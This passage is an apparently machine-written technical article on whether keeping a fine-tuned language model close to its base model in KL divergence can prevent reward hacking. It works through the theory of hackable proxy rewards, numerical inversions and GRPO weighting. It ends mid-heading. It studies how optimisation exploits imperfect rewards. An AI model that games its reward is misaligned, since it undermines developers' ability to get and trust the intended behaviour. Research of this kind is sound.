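# Whether staying close to a pretrained model in KL divergence makes unhackable rewards possible

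## Policies, proxy rewards and the neighbourhood of a pretrained model

Reward hacking occurs when a machine learning system scores better on the measure its developers chose while doing worse at what they wanted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, recall a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. Language models can fail in the same way because developers usually finish training them by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring rule rates them, and an algorithm makes highly rated responses more likely. The scoring rule is often itself a trained model that only roughly approximates human judgement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that maximising its score alone may exploit its errors, so developers commonly add a penalty that grows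 as the language model drifts from the version it started as. The question is whether an imperfect reward can become safe to optimise if the model may move only a little from where it started.

### Policies, returns and visit counts

Reinforcement learning describes behaviour in terms of states (the situations a system can be in) and actions (what it can do there). A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function R assigns a number to each state-action pair. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually multiplied by a discount factor for each step of delay. The expected return of a policy π, written J(π), is its average return over all sources of randomness.

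The true reward is the reward function that expresses what the developers want, and the proxy reward is the one the training algorithm optimises. Each assigns every policy an expected return, and so ranks the policies from worst to best.

Most of the theory rests on one way of rewriting J. Let F(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, discounted in the same way as the rewards. These numbers are the policy's visit counts, and

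J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a),

where the sum runs over every pair of state and action. A policy that takes an action worth 3 twice on average, and an action worth −1 four times, has an expected return of 6 − 4 = 2 (ignoring the discount). The policy and its environment enter the formula only through F, and the reward enters only as a list of weights. Expected return is therefore linear in the visit counts: a true reward and a proxy are two lists of weights on the same set of numbers. Skalse and colleagues single out this linearity as the reason why their requirement on proxies turns out to be so demanding.

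### A language model as a policy

Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, describe two ways to fit a language model into this scheme. In the first, each action is the choice of the next token (a word or a piece of one). The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and each action adds the chosen token to the end of that text to form the next state. The reward is zero at every step until the model emits the token that ends the response, and the reward for that last step is the score for the whole response.

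The visit counts take a simple form here. Text only gets longer, so a response passes through any given prefix at most once, and without discounting the visit count of a prefix and a token is just the probability that the model reaches that prefix and then adds that token. Only the final token earns anything. For that token the visit count is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the complete response, and the formula for J shrinks to

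J(π) = Σ μ(x) × π(y | x) × R(x, y),

where μ(x) is the probability of prompt x and π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers x with the response y.

This is also the formula for the second description, in which the model makes a single choice by picking one complete response to a prompt. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this one-step setting throughout. The two descriptions assign every model the same expected return, but their geometry differs. Token by token, the probability of a response is a product (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18 for three tokens), so J is not linear in the token probabilities. In the one-step form, J is linear in the probabilities of complete responses, which makes arguments about sets of policies much easier to follow. The list of possible responses is very long, but a cap on response length makes it finite,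 and the 2022 results assume finite sets of states and actions.

### Hackable and unhackable pairs

Skalse and colleagues wanted to know when it is safe to optimise a proxy. They began with a simpler question: when could optimising it make behaviour worse? Their definition takes two reward functions, R1 and R2, with expected returns J1 and J2, together with an environment and a policy set, meaning the collection of policies under consideration. The pair is hackable on that set if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

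J1(π) < J1(π′) and J2(π) > J2(π′).

If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls two such policies an inversion. Both inequalities are strict, so a change of policy that raises the proxy return but leaves the true return unchanged is not an inversion.

The 2022 paper illustrates the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. Suppose the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen. If the robot can clean any combination of rooms, including none, it has eight policies. No two of them form an inversion, because a better proxy score means at least one more clean room among the first two, and leaving the kitchen dirty lowers the true reward by at most 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning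 just the other two rooms on the proxy (1 to 0) but lower on the true reward (1 to 2), so this pair of rewards is hackable.

Whether a proxy is hackable depends on the set of policies as much as on the rewards. The first proxy, which ignores only the kitchen, was unhackable on the original eight policies but becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. For example, a policy that only cleans the attic, and does so half the time, has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 0.5. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and nothing else has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

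Two kinds of reward pair are unhackable but of little practical use. Skalse and colleagues call a reward trivial on a policy set if every policy in the set earns the same expected return under it. A trivial proxy can't be hacked because no change of policy within the set raises it, but this also means it offers nothing to optimise. They call two rewards equivalent on a policy set if both rank the policies in the same order. A proxy equivalent to the true reward can't be hacked either, but it is useless as a shortcut, because to write it down developers must already have captured every comparison that the true reward makes between policies in the set. Developers would like a proxy between these two extremes, one that leaves out some of what matters but never rises when the true reward falls.

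Such in-between pairs exist for functions in general. Skalse's later summary of the work, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, gives the example of tanh, which rises everywhere, and ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and rises for positive ones. Any step that raises ReLU also raises tanh, but among negative inputs tanh varies while ReLU stays flat. The 2022 theorem rules out pairs of rewards related in this way on any policy set with an open subset, roughly one with room to nudge a policy a little in every direction.

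The definition treats the true reward and the proxy symmetrically, although the concern behind it is only that a change of policy that raises the proxy may lower the true reward. The symmetry is harmless, because exchanging the names of π and π′ turns one reading into the other. Skalse and colleagues also considered counting only sequences of policies along which the proxy rises. They found that this changes nothing, since the two policies in an inversion already form such a sequence when ordered by increasing proxy reward.

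The definition also deliberately avoids assumptions about the training algorithm, because optimisation in deep reinforcement learning is poorly understood and its results are erratic. It does not assume that the algorithm finds the best policy for the proxy, follows a particular path, or avoids sudden jumps to new behaviour. An unhackable proxy would therefore be safe however the algorithm behaved. But calling a pair hackable is a weak claim, because it means only that a harmful improvement exists somewhere in the policy set, and training may never find it.

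### Measuring closeness

The usual measure of how far a tuned model has moved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from the base policy, which is the pretrained or supervised model where fine-tuning starts. For a single prompt it is

KL(π ‖ π_base) = Σ π(y) × ln(π(y) / π_base(y)),

summed over responses. The unit is the nat, after the natural logarithm. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with base probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and fine-tuning changes them to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Response A contributes 0.6 × ln(1.2), about 0.109. B contributes nothing, and C contributes 0.1 × ln(0.5), about −0.069. The divergence is 0.040 nats. A policy that always answers C lies much further out, at ln(1/0.2) = 1.61 nats. In general, making a response certain costs the logarithm of one over its base probability.

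This distance is the same whether it is computed over tokens or whole responses. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) notes that the divergence between two distributions over whole responses is a sum of token-level terms, averaged over text that the tuned model writes.

If the base policy gives a response probability zero, any policy that gives it more than zero is at infinite KL divergence from the base. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, therefore assume that the base policy has full support, meaning that it gives every response a probability above zero; any response with zero probability would be dropped from the candidates. Language models meet this condition in a rather formal sense. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, notes that token probabilities are usually above zero, while the probabilities of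 whole sequences can be astronomically small. For example, a response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.01, has a base probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰. A policy that always gives this response has a KL divergence of about 460 nats from the base policy, which is large but finite.

A KL ball is the set of all policies whose KL divergence from the base policy is at most some radius τ. With radius 0.05, the ball in the three-response example contains the policy (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and excludes the policy that always answers C. When there are many prompts, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) limits the divergence on every prompt separately, whereas Huang and colleagues limit the average over prompts. Limiting the average is the looser condition. Over 1,000 equally likely prompts, an average of 0.1 nats allows a divergence of 100 nats on one prompt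 if the policy matches the base policy on all the others.

### From a penalty to a ball

Developers rarely impose a ball directly. They train the model to maximise

J_proxy(π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_base),

where the coefficient β sets the price of each nat. The exact solution is an exponential tilt of the base policy: multiply each response's base probability by exp(proxy reward / β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the three-response example, let the proxy give 1 to response A and 0 to the others.

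| Coefficient β | Probability of A at the optimum | KL from the base policy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.328 |
| 0.1 | above 0.999 | 0.693 |

The optimal policy for each penalty coefficient lies at some KL divergence from the pretrained model. Gölz and colleagues prove that this policy also has the highest proxy return in the ball of that radius. If another policy in the ball had a higher proxy return, its divergence would be no larger, so its penalised score would also be higher, and the first policy would not be optimal. They also prove the converse, that for every radius there is a coefficient whose optimum is the best policy in that ball. In the example, the ball no longer constrains the choice of policy once its radius reaches ln 2, about 0.693, because the policy that always answers A then fits inside, and the coefficient can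 be zero.

So the penalty and the ball are interchangeable in their optimum, but less so as descriptions of a training run. With a penalty, the radius is an outcome that depends on the base model, the scale of the reward and β. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tunes β to reach a desired divergence.

The guarantee for a given β can also be very loose. The optimal policy must score at least as well on the penalised objective as the base policy, whose penalty is zero, so its divergence is at most the gain in proxy return divided by β. With a proxy that runs from 0 to 1 and a β of 0.001, that allows up to 1,000 nats, more than twice the divergence needed to make the 10⁻²⁰⁰ response above certain. Training need not go nearly that far, but the penalty alone does not rule it out. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which a penalty weak enough to permit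 substantial improvement also lets the probability of the best response fall exponentially during training before the penalty has much effect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such training, describes runs in which the reward rises steadily, the divergence from the base model grows without limit, and results on held-out tests fall, typically between steps 100 and 300.

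The reference policy sometimes changes during training. *Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) used a KL coefficient of 0.0001 and periodically replaced the reference policy with a recent snapshot of the model in training, because the penalty had begun to dominate the loss and progress had slowed. Each reset returns the measured divergence to zero, so the penalty doesn't limit how far the model can eventually move from the original model.

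The penalty may also fail to work as written. Shah and colleagues examined four common ways of coding it and found that only one gives the correct gradient on average. In another, the penalty's gradient averages zero, so it adds noise without pulling the policy towards the base model. Some developers omit the penalty altogether. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, omits it to save memory and computation. A result about a fixed KL ball can therefore be applied to an actual run only after checking that the run stayed inside such a ball.

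### Why the ball looks like an answer

Skalse and colleagues conclude that unless developers give up optimising rewards, they must in practice prevent reward hacking "by limiting the set of possible policies, or controlling (e.g. limiting) optimization". A KL penalty appears to do both, because it keeps the optimum close to a model whose behaviour is already tolerable and limits how strongly training can optimise the proxy. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), most earlier work on reward hacking takes this approach.

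Skalse thinks that staying close to a pretrained model in KL divergence does not avoid the theorem, because the policies close to a base policy still contain an open subset. One can reply that the theorem does not apply to a finite set of policies, or that a real network cannot reach every policy within the KL limit. One can also accept the theorem and argue that strict unhackability was too strong a requirement.

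## The view that the KL ball is still too large

Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions, whatever its dynamics. If a set of policies contains an open subset, a non-trivial proxy is unhackable with respect to a non-trivial true reward only if both rank the policies in exactly the same order. Skalse later included policies "sufficiently close to a given base policy" in a list of sets that the theorem covers. On this view, a KL ball is still too large, however small its radius.

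A policy can be written as a list of action probabilities. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the last one follows from the others, and with |S| states and |A| actions a policy has |S| × (|A| − 1) free coordinates. A set of policies is open if every policy in it is the centre of some small ball, in these coordinates, that lies entirely inside the set. Every policy in an open set gives every action a positive probability, because a ball around a policy with a zero probability would include points with negative probabilities. The theorem only requires the policy set to contain one such open set, which may be tiny, and the rest of the policy set may have any shape.

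### Why ranking outcomes correctly is not enough

A proxy can be hackable even if it never ranks two individual outcomes in the wrong order. The 2022 paper illustrates this with an agent on a line, where the true reward is a smooth hill and the proxy is a step. Suppose three places have true rewards of 0.1, 0.4 and 1, and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 1. An agent that stays at the middle place earns a true reward of 0.4 and a proxy reward of 1. An agent that goes to either outer place with equal probability earns an average true reward of 0.55 and an average proxy reward of 0.5. Switching from the gamble to the middle place doubles the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

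Expected return is an average over random outcomes, so it depends on the sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as on their order. This is why no two expected returns are related in the way tanh and ReLU are when policies can randomise freely.

### The argument from mixing

Skalse and colleagues begin with an argument about non-stationary policies, which can use the whole history of a run as well as the current state. If two rewards are unhackable and non-trivial on the set of all such policies, then some policy π* must have the highest return under both. This is the policy with the highest J2 among those with the highest J1. Any policy with a higher J2 would have a lower J1, so the two policies would form an inversion. By the same reasoning, some policy π⊥ has the lowest return under both.

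Suppose a policy tosses a weighted coin at the start, then follows π* for the whole run with probability λ and π⊥ otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both returns rise linearly from their lowest value to their highest. Any policy π therefore matches exactly one of these mixtures on J1, with weight α, and exactly one on J2, with weight β. If α were smaller than β, the mixture with the weight halfway between them would have a higher J1 than π and a lower J2, which is an inversion. An inversion also occurs if α is larger. So α and β are equal for every policy, both returns rise with this one number, and the two rewards are equivalent.

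The argument fails for stationary policies, which choose actions based on the current state alone, because a mixture of two of them is usually not stationary. The 2022 paper gives the example of an agent in a hallway. If the agent mixes "always go left" with "always go right", it chooses a direction once and keeps to it, whereas if it averages their action probabilities, it chooses again at every step and behaves quite differently.

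Language models don't have this problem. Their state contains all the text so far, so a mixture of two language-model policies is also a policy of the same kind. In the one-step description, mixing averages the probabilities of complete responses.

The argument works even inside a KL ball. KL divergence is convex, so the divergence of a mixture is at most the weighted average of the divergences of its parts. If two policies lie in the ball, so do all their mixtures. We can then take π* and π⊥ to be the best and worst policies in the ball and repeat the argument unchanged. For a language model with a finite list of responses, this proves that if two rewards are unhackable and non-trivial on a KL ball, they are equivalent on it.

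### The proof for stationary policies

The general theorem also covers policy sets that are not closed under mixing. Its proof works with visit counts instead of policies, because returns are linear in visit counts. It first checks that if the policy set leaves room for small changes around a policy, the corresponding set of visit counts leaves room for small changes around that policy's counts.

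Let w(s) be the expected discounted number of visits to state s. The visit count of an action is then

F(s, a) = w(s) × π(a | s).

Policies in an open set give every action a positive probability, so they reach every reachable state, and w(s) is above zero. Dividing a policy's visit counts by w(s) therefore recovers the policy, so two different policies in the set never have the same visit counts.

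The visit counts form a list of |S| × |A| numbers that cannot all vary freely. Their total is always 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and this removes one dimension. Skalse and colleagues find the other restrictions through potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward. If Φ averages zero over the starting states, the additions cancel on average over a run, so no policy's expected return changes. There are |S| − 1 independent ways to change the reward like this, and each removes another dimension. That leaves |S| × (|A| − 1) dimensions, the same number as for policies.

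The last step of this part uses the invariance of domain theorem, a standard result in topology, under which a continuous one-to-one map between spaces of equal dimension sends open sets to open sets. The visit counts of an open set of policies therefore form an open set, which is Lemma 1 of the 2022 paper. The lemma is obvious in the one-step description of a language model, because the visit count of a response is its probability multiplied by the fixed probability of the prompt.

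Next, let f be the visit counts of a policy in the open set. The points with the same J1 as f form the first reward's level plane, with higher returns on one side and lower returns on the other. The second reward also has a level plane through f. If the planes differ, they cross at f and divide the space around it into four wedges. In one wedge, J1 is higher than at f and J2 is lower. However thin this wedge is, its edge passes through f, so any open set around f contains part of it. Every point in that part belongs to an actual policy, which forms an inversion with the original policy.

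Let r1 and r2 be the two reward vectors after removing any component that has no effect on returns, and let θ be the angle between them. Moving in the direction r1/|r1| − r2/|r2| raises J1 at the rate |r1|(1 − cos θ) and lowers J2 at the rate |r2|(1 − cos θ). Both rates are positive, so this direction points into the wedge, unless θ is zero, in which case one reward vector is a positive multiple of the other.

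The last step extends the result from the patch to the whole policy set. Suppose any two policies in the set have equal J1. We can shrink the arrows from f to their visit counts by the same factor until both tips lie inside the patch. Because J1 is linear, this scales the J1 gap between the policies by that factor, so the gap stays zero and the tips lie on one level plane of the first reward. If the reward pair is unhackable, that is also a level plane of the second reward, so the tips have equal J2. Scaling the arrows back up keeps the J2 gap at zero, so the original policies have equal J2 as well.

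So every tie under one reward is also a tie under the other. Two rewards with the same ties and no inversions rank the policies in the same order.

### Policies that perform well or hardly randomise

Skalse and colleagues consider two ways to exclude policies that no sensible training run would produce, but neither helps, because both of the remaining sets of policies contain an open subset. One restriction keeps only policies whose return is within ε of the best possible, for some ε above zero. The other keeps only nearly deterministic policies, which in every state take some action with probability at least δ, for some δ below 1.

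For the near-optimal set, we can take an optimal policy and add a small amount of random action in every state. The return changes continuously with the policy, so if the added randomness is small enough, the new policy and all policies close to it have returns within ε of the best. For the nearly deterministic set, we can take a policy that chooses its main action with a probability between δ and 1 and spreads the rest over the other actions. All its probabilities can change slightly in either direction while the policy stays in the set.

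So training that reliably finds good policies, even ones very close to the optimum, does not make a proxy unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* reaches the same conclusion for both sets by a different proof.

### Room inside a KL ball

Skalse states without proof that the theorem covers sets of policies close to a base policy. For a KL ball around a base policy with full support, the proof takes a few lines.

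Consider one prompt. Write b(y) for the base probability of response y and q for the smallest of these probabilities. Let π be another policy, and let d(y) = π(y) − b(y) be the change in the probability of each response. The logarithm of a number is never more than that number minus 1, and therefore

KL(π ‖ b) = Σ π(y) × ln(π(y) / b(y)) ≤ Σ π(y) × (π(y) / b(y) − 1) = Σ d(y)² / b(y).

The sum on the right is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of distance that gives heavy weight to changes in the probabilities of rare responses. Every b(y) is at least q, so the sum is at most |d|²/q, where |d| is the Euclidean distance between the two policies.

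If |d| is less than √(τq), the KL divergence is less than τ. If |d| is also less than q, no probability is zero. Every policy within Euclidean distance min(q, √(τq)) of the base therefore has full support and lies in the KL ball of radius τ. These policies form an open set, so Theorem 1 applies.

For the base policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and a KL radius of 0.05 nats, the guaranteed distance is the smaller of 0.2 and √0.01, which is 0.1. The KL ball extends further than this in some directions. For example, the policy (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) is at a distance of 0.14 from the base policy but has a divergence of only 0.040 nats.

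In a real language model the guaranteed distance is very small. If the rarest response has probability 10⁻²⁰⁰, the distance is at most 10⁻²⁰⁰. The theorem still holds, because it sets no minimum size for the open subset. Some inversions may also be larger than this distance, because the estimate has to allow for changes in every direction, including to the rarest response, while an inversion may only require shifting probability among a few common responses.

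With many prompts, a separate limit of τ on each prompt's divergence still lets the policy vary around the base policy on every prompt. A limit of τ on the average divergence is looser, so it allows at least as much variation. The conclusion also holds token by token, because the divergence is zero at the base policy and changes continuously with the token probabilities. The theorem can be avoided only by setting the radius to zero, which leaves only the base policy in the ball.

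### An inversion with three responses

In one example, a base policy produces responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and their proxy rewards are 0, 1.5 and 2. The proxy ranks the responses correctly, and its only error is scoring B too high. The base policy has a true return of 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.70 and a proxy return of 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.85.

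Moving 0.02 of probability from A to B raises the true return by 0.02 and the proxy return by 0.03. Moving 0.03 from C to B lowers the true return by 0.03 and the proxy return by 0.015. Together, the two transfers raise the proxy return by 0.015 and lower the true return by 0.01. Smaller steps in the same direction also raise the proxy return and lower the true return.

| Policy (A, B, C) | Proxy return | True return | KL from the base policy (nats) |
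| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.48, 0.35, 0.17 | 0.865 | 0.69 | 0.0067 |
| 0.498, 0.305, 0.197 | 0.8515 | 0.699 | 0.000068 |
| 0.4998, 0.3005, 0.1997 | 0.85015 | 0.6999 | 0.00000068 |

Close to the base policy, the KL divergence is roughly half the chi-squared sum, so it grows with the square of the step. A step ten times smaller has about a hundredth of the divergence, but the loss of true return shrinks only tenfold. A smaller ball therefore reduces this kind of harm, but no positive radius removes it.

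The example also shows how accurate the proxy would have to be. If a step moves an amount a from A to B and an amount c from C to B, the true return changes by a − c and the proxy return by 1.5a − 0.5c. The proxy return rises and the true return falls whenever c is more than a but less than 3a. If the proxy score for B were 1.001 instead of 1.5, the same would happen for any c between a and about 1.002a. This range is very narrow, but it disappears only when the score is exactly 1.

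Another way to picture the error is as the angle between the two reward vectors. Subtracting the average from each vector doesn't affect comparisons between policies, and it gives a true reward of (−1, 0, 1) and a proxy of about (−1.17, 0.33, 0.83). The angle between these is about 16 degrees. In the plane of possible changes to the three probabilities, half of all directions raise the proxy return, and about 9% of those lower the true return.

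Here "always answer C" is the best policy under both rewards, so a training run that fully maximised the proxy would also maximise the true reward. The pair is still hackable because the two rewards rank some policies in the table in opposite orders.

### What survives with many prompts

The theorem leaves room for some differences between the proxy and the true reward. For a language model in the one-step description, with a policy set that has an open subset, an unhackable and non-trivial pair must have the form

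proxy(x, y) = c × true(x, y) + k(x),

where c is a single positive constant for all prompts and k(x) is an offset that may differ from prompt to prompt. The offset is harmless because the model must answer every prompt somehow. It adds the same amount to the expected return of every policy, whichever responses the policy favours.

This is a special case of a result by Skalse and Abate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the only three ways to change a reward function without changing how it orders policies: potential shaping, multiplying the reward by a positive constant, and redistributing reward among the states that may follow an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. In the one-step description, potential shaping becomes the prompt offset, and there is nothing to redistribute because the choice of a response determines the text that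 follows.

The scale must be the same for all prompts because a change of policy can lower the return on one prompt while raising it on another. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and each has a good response with a true reward of 1 and a bad response with a true reward of 0. The base policy gives each response probability 0.50. The proxy scores the good response 1 on the first prompt and 3 on the second, and scores both bad responses 0, so it ranks the responses to each prompt correctly. A new policy lowers the probability of the good response to 0.48 on the first prompt and raises it to 0.51 on the second. The true return falls from 0.500 to 0.495, while the proxy return rises from 1.000 to 1.005. The average KL divergence from the base policy is about 0.0005 nats.

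Reward models often add an arbitrary offset to all their scores for a prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) explains that developers commonly train them on pairs of responses to the same prompt with the Bradley–Terry method, which uses only the difference between the two scores. The offset therefore has no effect in training, but it can matter in other uses. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski selected the highest-scoring 30% of responses from a pool covering many prompts, subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score lowered the rated helpfulness of the selection for all six main reward models they tested, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Offsets affect that selection because it can take more responses from one prompt than from another, which fine-tuning on a fixed set of prompts cannot do.

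The scale of a reward model's scores is a more serious problem. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note that common benchmarks for reward models compare only responses to the same prompt. A reward model could get every comparison right and still be hackable, either because it weights prompts wrongly or because the gaps between its scores are wrong, as in the three-response example.

Developers also change the weights of prompts on purpose. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which the task was to complete polite refusals on various subjects. Because the reward model's scores had a different scale for each subject, the experiment subtracted each prompt's average score and divided by its standard deviation. By the formula above, the subtraction is harmless, but the division changes how much each prompt counts. If the original scores had matched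 the true reward, the rescaled ones would have been hackable. If the original scales were wrong, the division might have brought them closer to the true ones, but the pair would be unhackable only if the scales matched exactly.

Something similar happens in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and compares their scores. GRPO divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analyses GRPO on problems where a program marks each answer right or wrong. For large groups, the division makes training maximise the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p, where p is the model's success rate on a problem. A small gain in p then counts in proportion to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 for a problem that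 the model solves half the time and about 4.6 for one that it solves 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick calculate that, on a dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems, extremely easy or hard problems supply 24.7% of the training signal with the division and 13.9% without it.

Suppose success on the easier of those two problems falls from 50% to 47% while success on the harder one rises from 5% to 7%. The average success rate drops from 27.5% to 27%, but the average of 2 arcsin √p rises from about 1.011 to 1.023, even though every answer is marked correctly. Theorem 1 does not apply here, because the weight of each problem changes with the policy and the objective is not an expected return. But the inversion has the same cause, and the Dr. GRPO variant removes it by leaving out the division.

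### Responses that the base policy rules out

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a paper on reward hacking in training with checkable answers, assumes a base policy with full support, as Gölz and colleagues do. Without this assumption, the theorem still applies, but to a smaller space.

Suppose there is a fourth response, D, with a base probability of zero. No KL ball of finite radius contains a policy that gives D a positive probability, so the ball lies within the set of distributions that give D zero probability. This set is a face of the simplex of all probability distributions over the four responses. The base policy gives A, B and C positive probability, so the earlier estimate for the Euclidean distance still works within the face, with q as the smallest positive base probability, and the ball contains a set that is open within the face.

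Deleting D from the list of responses then gives an ordinary case of Theorem 1. On A, B and C, an unhackable and non-trivial proxy must still equal the true reward times a positive constant plus an offset, but its score for D can be anything. Giving a million points to a harmful response does not make a proxy hackable if no policy in the ball can produce that response.

A policy in the ball can't add a response that the base policy excludes, but it can drop one that the base policy includes. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026), which studies KL balls around uncertain transition probabilities, derives the exact radius at which this becomes possible. Dropping a response with base probability b requires a KL divergence of at least −ln(1 − b) nats, which is achieved by scaling up all the other probabilities in proportion. For the base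 policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), dropping C requires at least 0.223 nats, and every policy in a ball of smaller radius keeps all three responses.

The exception is of limited use for actual language models, because the base policy usually gives unwanted responses a very low probability rather than zero. A developer could block certain outputs entirely, but would have to identify them first. The proxy would also still need to match the true reward exactly, up to scale and offset, on all the remaining outputs.

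### A second proof, from gradients

In May 2026, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gave another proof of the theorem as part of a study of agents that plan or train in an imperfect model of their environment, such as a simulator. In this setting, the reward is correct but the predicted consequences of actions are not. Expected return is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities, so the new proof cannot use the level planes of the 2022 proof and compares gradients instead. The gradient of J at a policy is the direction in which a small change of policy raises J fastest.

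Lemma 1 of the paper shows that J is a rational function of the policy, meaning one polynomial in the action probabilities divided by another. For example, suppose an agent can continue, which earns 1 and returns it to the same state, or stop, which earns nothing and ends the run. If it continues with probability p, its expected return is p/(1 − γp). In general, the expected returns from the states satisfy linear equations whose coefficients depend on the policy, and Cramer's rule gives each return as a ratio of two determinants. If an expression built from rational functions and their derivatives is zero throughout a small open patch of policies, it is zero for every policy with full support.

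Lemma 2, the local inversion lemma, applies to a policy π in an open set and a direction v along which J1 rises and J2 falls. For small ε, the difference in each return between π + εv and π − εv is close to 2ε times that return's slope along v, with an error that shrinks with ε². Once ε is small enough, π + εv has the higher J1 and the lower J2. Both policies also lie in the set because it is open, so they form an inversion with π halfway between them.

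Lemma 3 covers the case in which Lemma 2 yields nothing. Suppose that, on an open patch, the gradients of the two returns point in the same direction wherever both are nonzero. If neither return is constant, the returns must order all policies identically, including those far outside the patch. The proof uses the Gram determinant of the two gradients, which is zero exactly when they lie along the same line. It is zero on the patch, so by rigidity it is zero for all policies with full support. Neither gradient vanishes at any of these policies, so the gradients cannot switch from pointing in the same direction to pointing in opposite directions.

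This fact about the gradients implies that J1 and J2 order policies the same way. Any two policies with full support and equal J1 can be joined by a path along which J1 stays constant. The path is always perpendicular to the gradient of J1, and therefore to the gradient of J2, so J2 stays constant too. This means J2 depends only on J1, and it increases with J1 because the gradients point the same way. Continuity extends the result to policies that give some actions probability zero.

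The theorem follows from comparing the gradients of the two returns at each policy in the patch. If the gradients lie along different lines or point in opposite directions, some direction raises one return and lowers the other, so there is an inversion by Lemma 2. If neither case occurs anywhere in the patch, the two returns are equivalent by Lemma 3. Two non-trivial returns that are not equivalent must therefore have an inversion on any policy set with an open subset, whether they differ because of the reward or because of the predicted consequences of actions.

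The new proof partly depends on the old one, because it uses the 2022 lemma on visit counts to show that the gradients do not vanish and that a path joins policies with equal returns. Its main advantage for the question about KL is that it shows where inversions are. In the one-step description of a language model, returns are linear in the response probabilities, so each gradient is the same at every policy. If the gradients of the proxy and the true return differ in direction anywhere, they therefore differ at the base policy, and by Lemma 2 the base policy is in the middle of an inversion. Centring the ball on a better-behaved model with full support would not help, because that model would also be in the middle of an inversion.

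Both proofs depend on being able to nudge a policy in every direction, which a finite set of policies does not allow.

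## The view that a finite set of policies offers a way out

Skalse and colleagues found that their impossibility result, Theorem 1, does not carry over to finite policy sets. Under their Theorem 2, if at least two policies in a finite set have different visit counts, every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable on that set but not equivalent to the true reward. The set of all deterministic policies, which take one fixed action in each state, is finite when the environment has finitely many states and actions. The set of policies that a computer can store is also finite, because the computer keeps each weight of a network in a limited number of bits. On this view, Theorem 2 covers actual fine-tuning, while Theorem 1 describes an idealised continuum of policies.

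### Turning a reward until two policies tie

The proof of Theorem 2 gradually changes the true reward R into its negative, −R, which ranks every pair of policies in the opposite order. Expected returns change continuously, so two policies must tie before their ranking can reverse. A finite set has finitely many pairs, so there is a first moment at which two policies that R ranks strictly become tied. The proxy is the reward at that moment. It is unhackable with respect to R because no ranking has reversed, and it is not equivalent to R because it ties two policies that R ranks strictly. With infinitely many policies there may be no first moment, because ties can appear arbitrarily soon after the start.

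The path must also avoid trivial rewards. A straight line from R to −R passes through the zero reward, where all policies have equal value, so the path has to go around it. This is possible if the trivial rewards form a subspace with at least two fewer dimensions than the space of all rewards, just as a path in a room can go around a thin pole but not through a wall.

In the earlier example, the responses A, B and C have true rewards 0, 1 and 2. Suppose the policy set contains only "always A", "always B" and "always C". With A's score fixed at 0, the scores of B and C form the point (1, 2) in a plane. The only trivial reward in this plane is (0, 0), so rotating the point around the origin to (−1, −2) avoids it. If the point turns clockwise, the first tie is between B and C, at about (1.58, 1.58). If it turns anticlockwise, the first tie is between A and B, at about (0, 2.24). After rescaling,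 these ties give the proxies (0, 1, 1), which rewards B and C equally, and (0, 0, 1), which rewards only C.

Both proxies are unhackable on the three policies, but adding one more policy can change that, as with the agent on a line. For example, the proxy (0, 1, 1) becomes hackable if the model may also choose A with probability 0.4 and C with probability 0.6.

### When all the policies lie on one line

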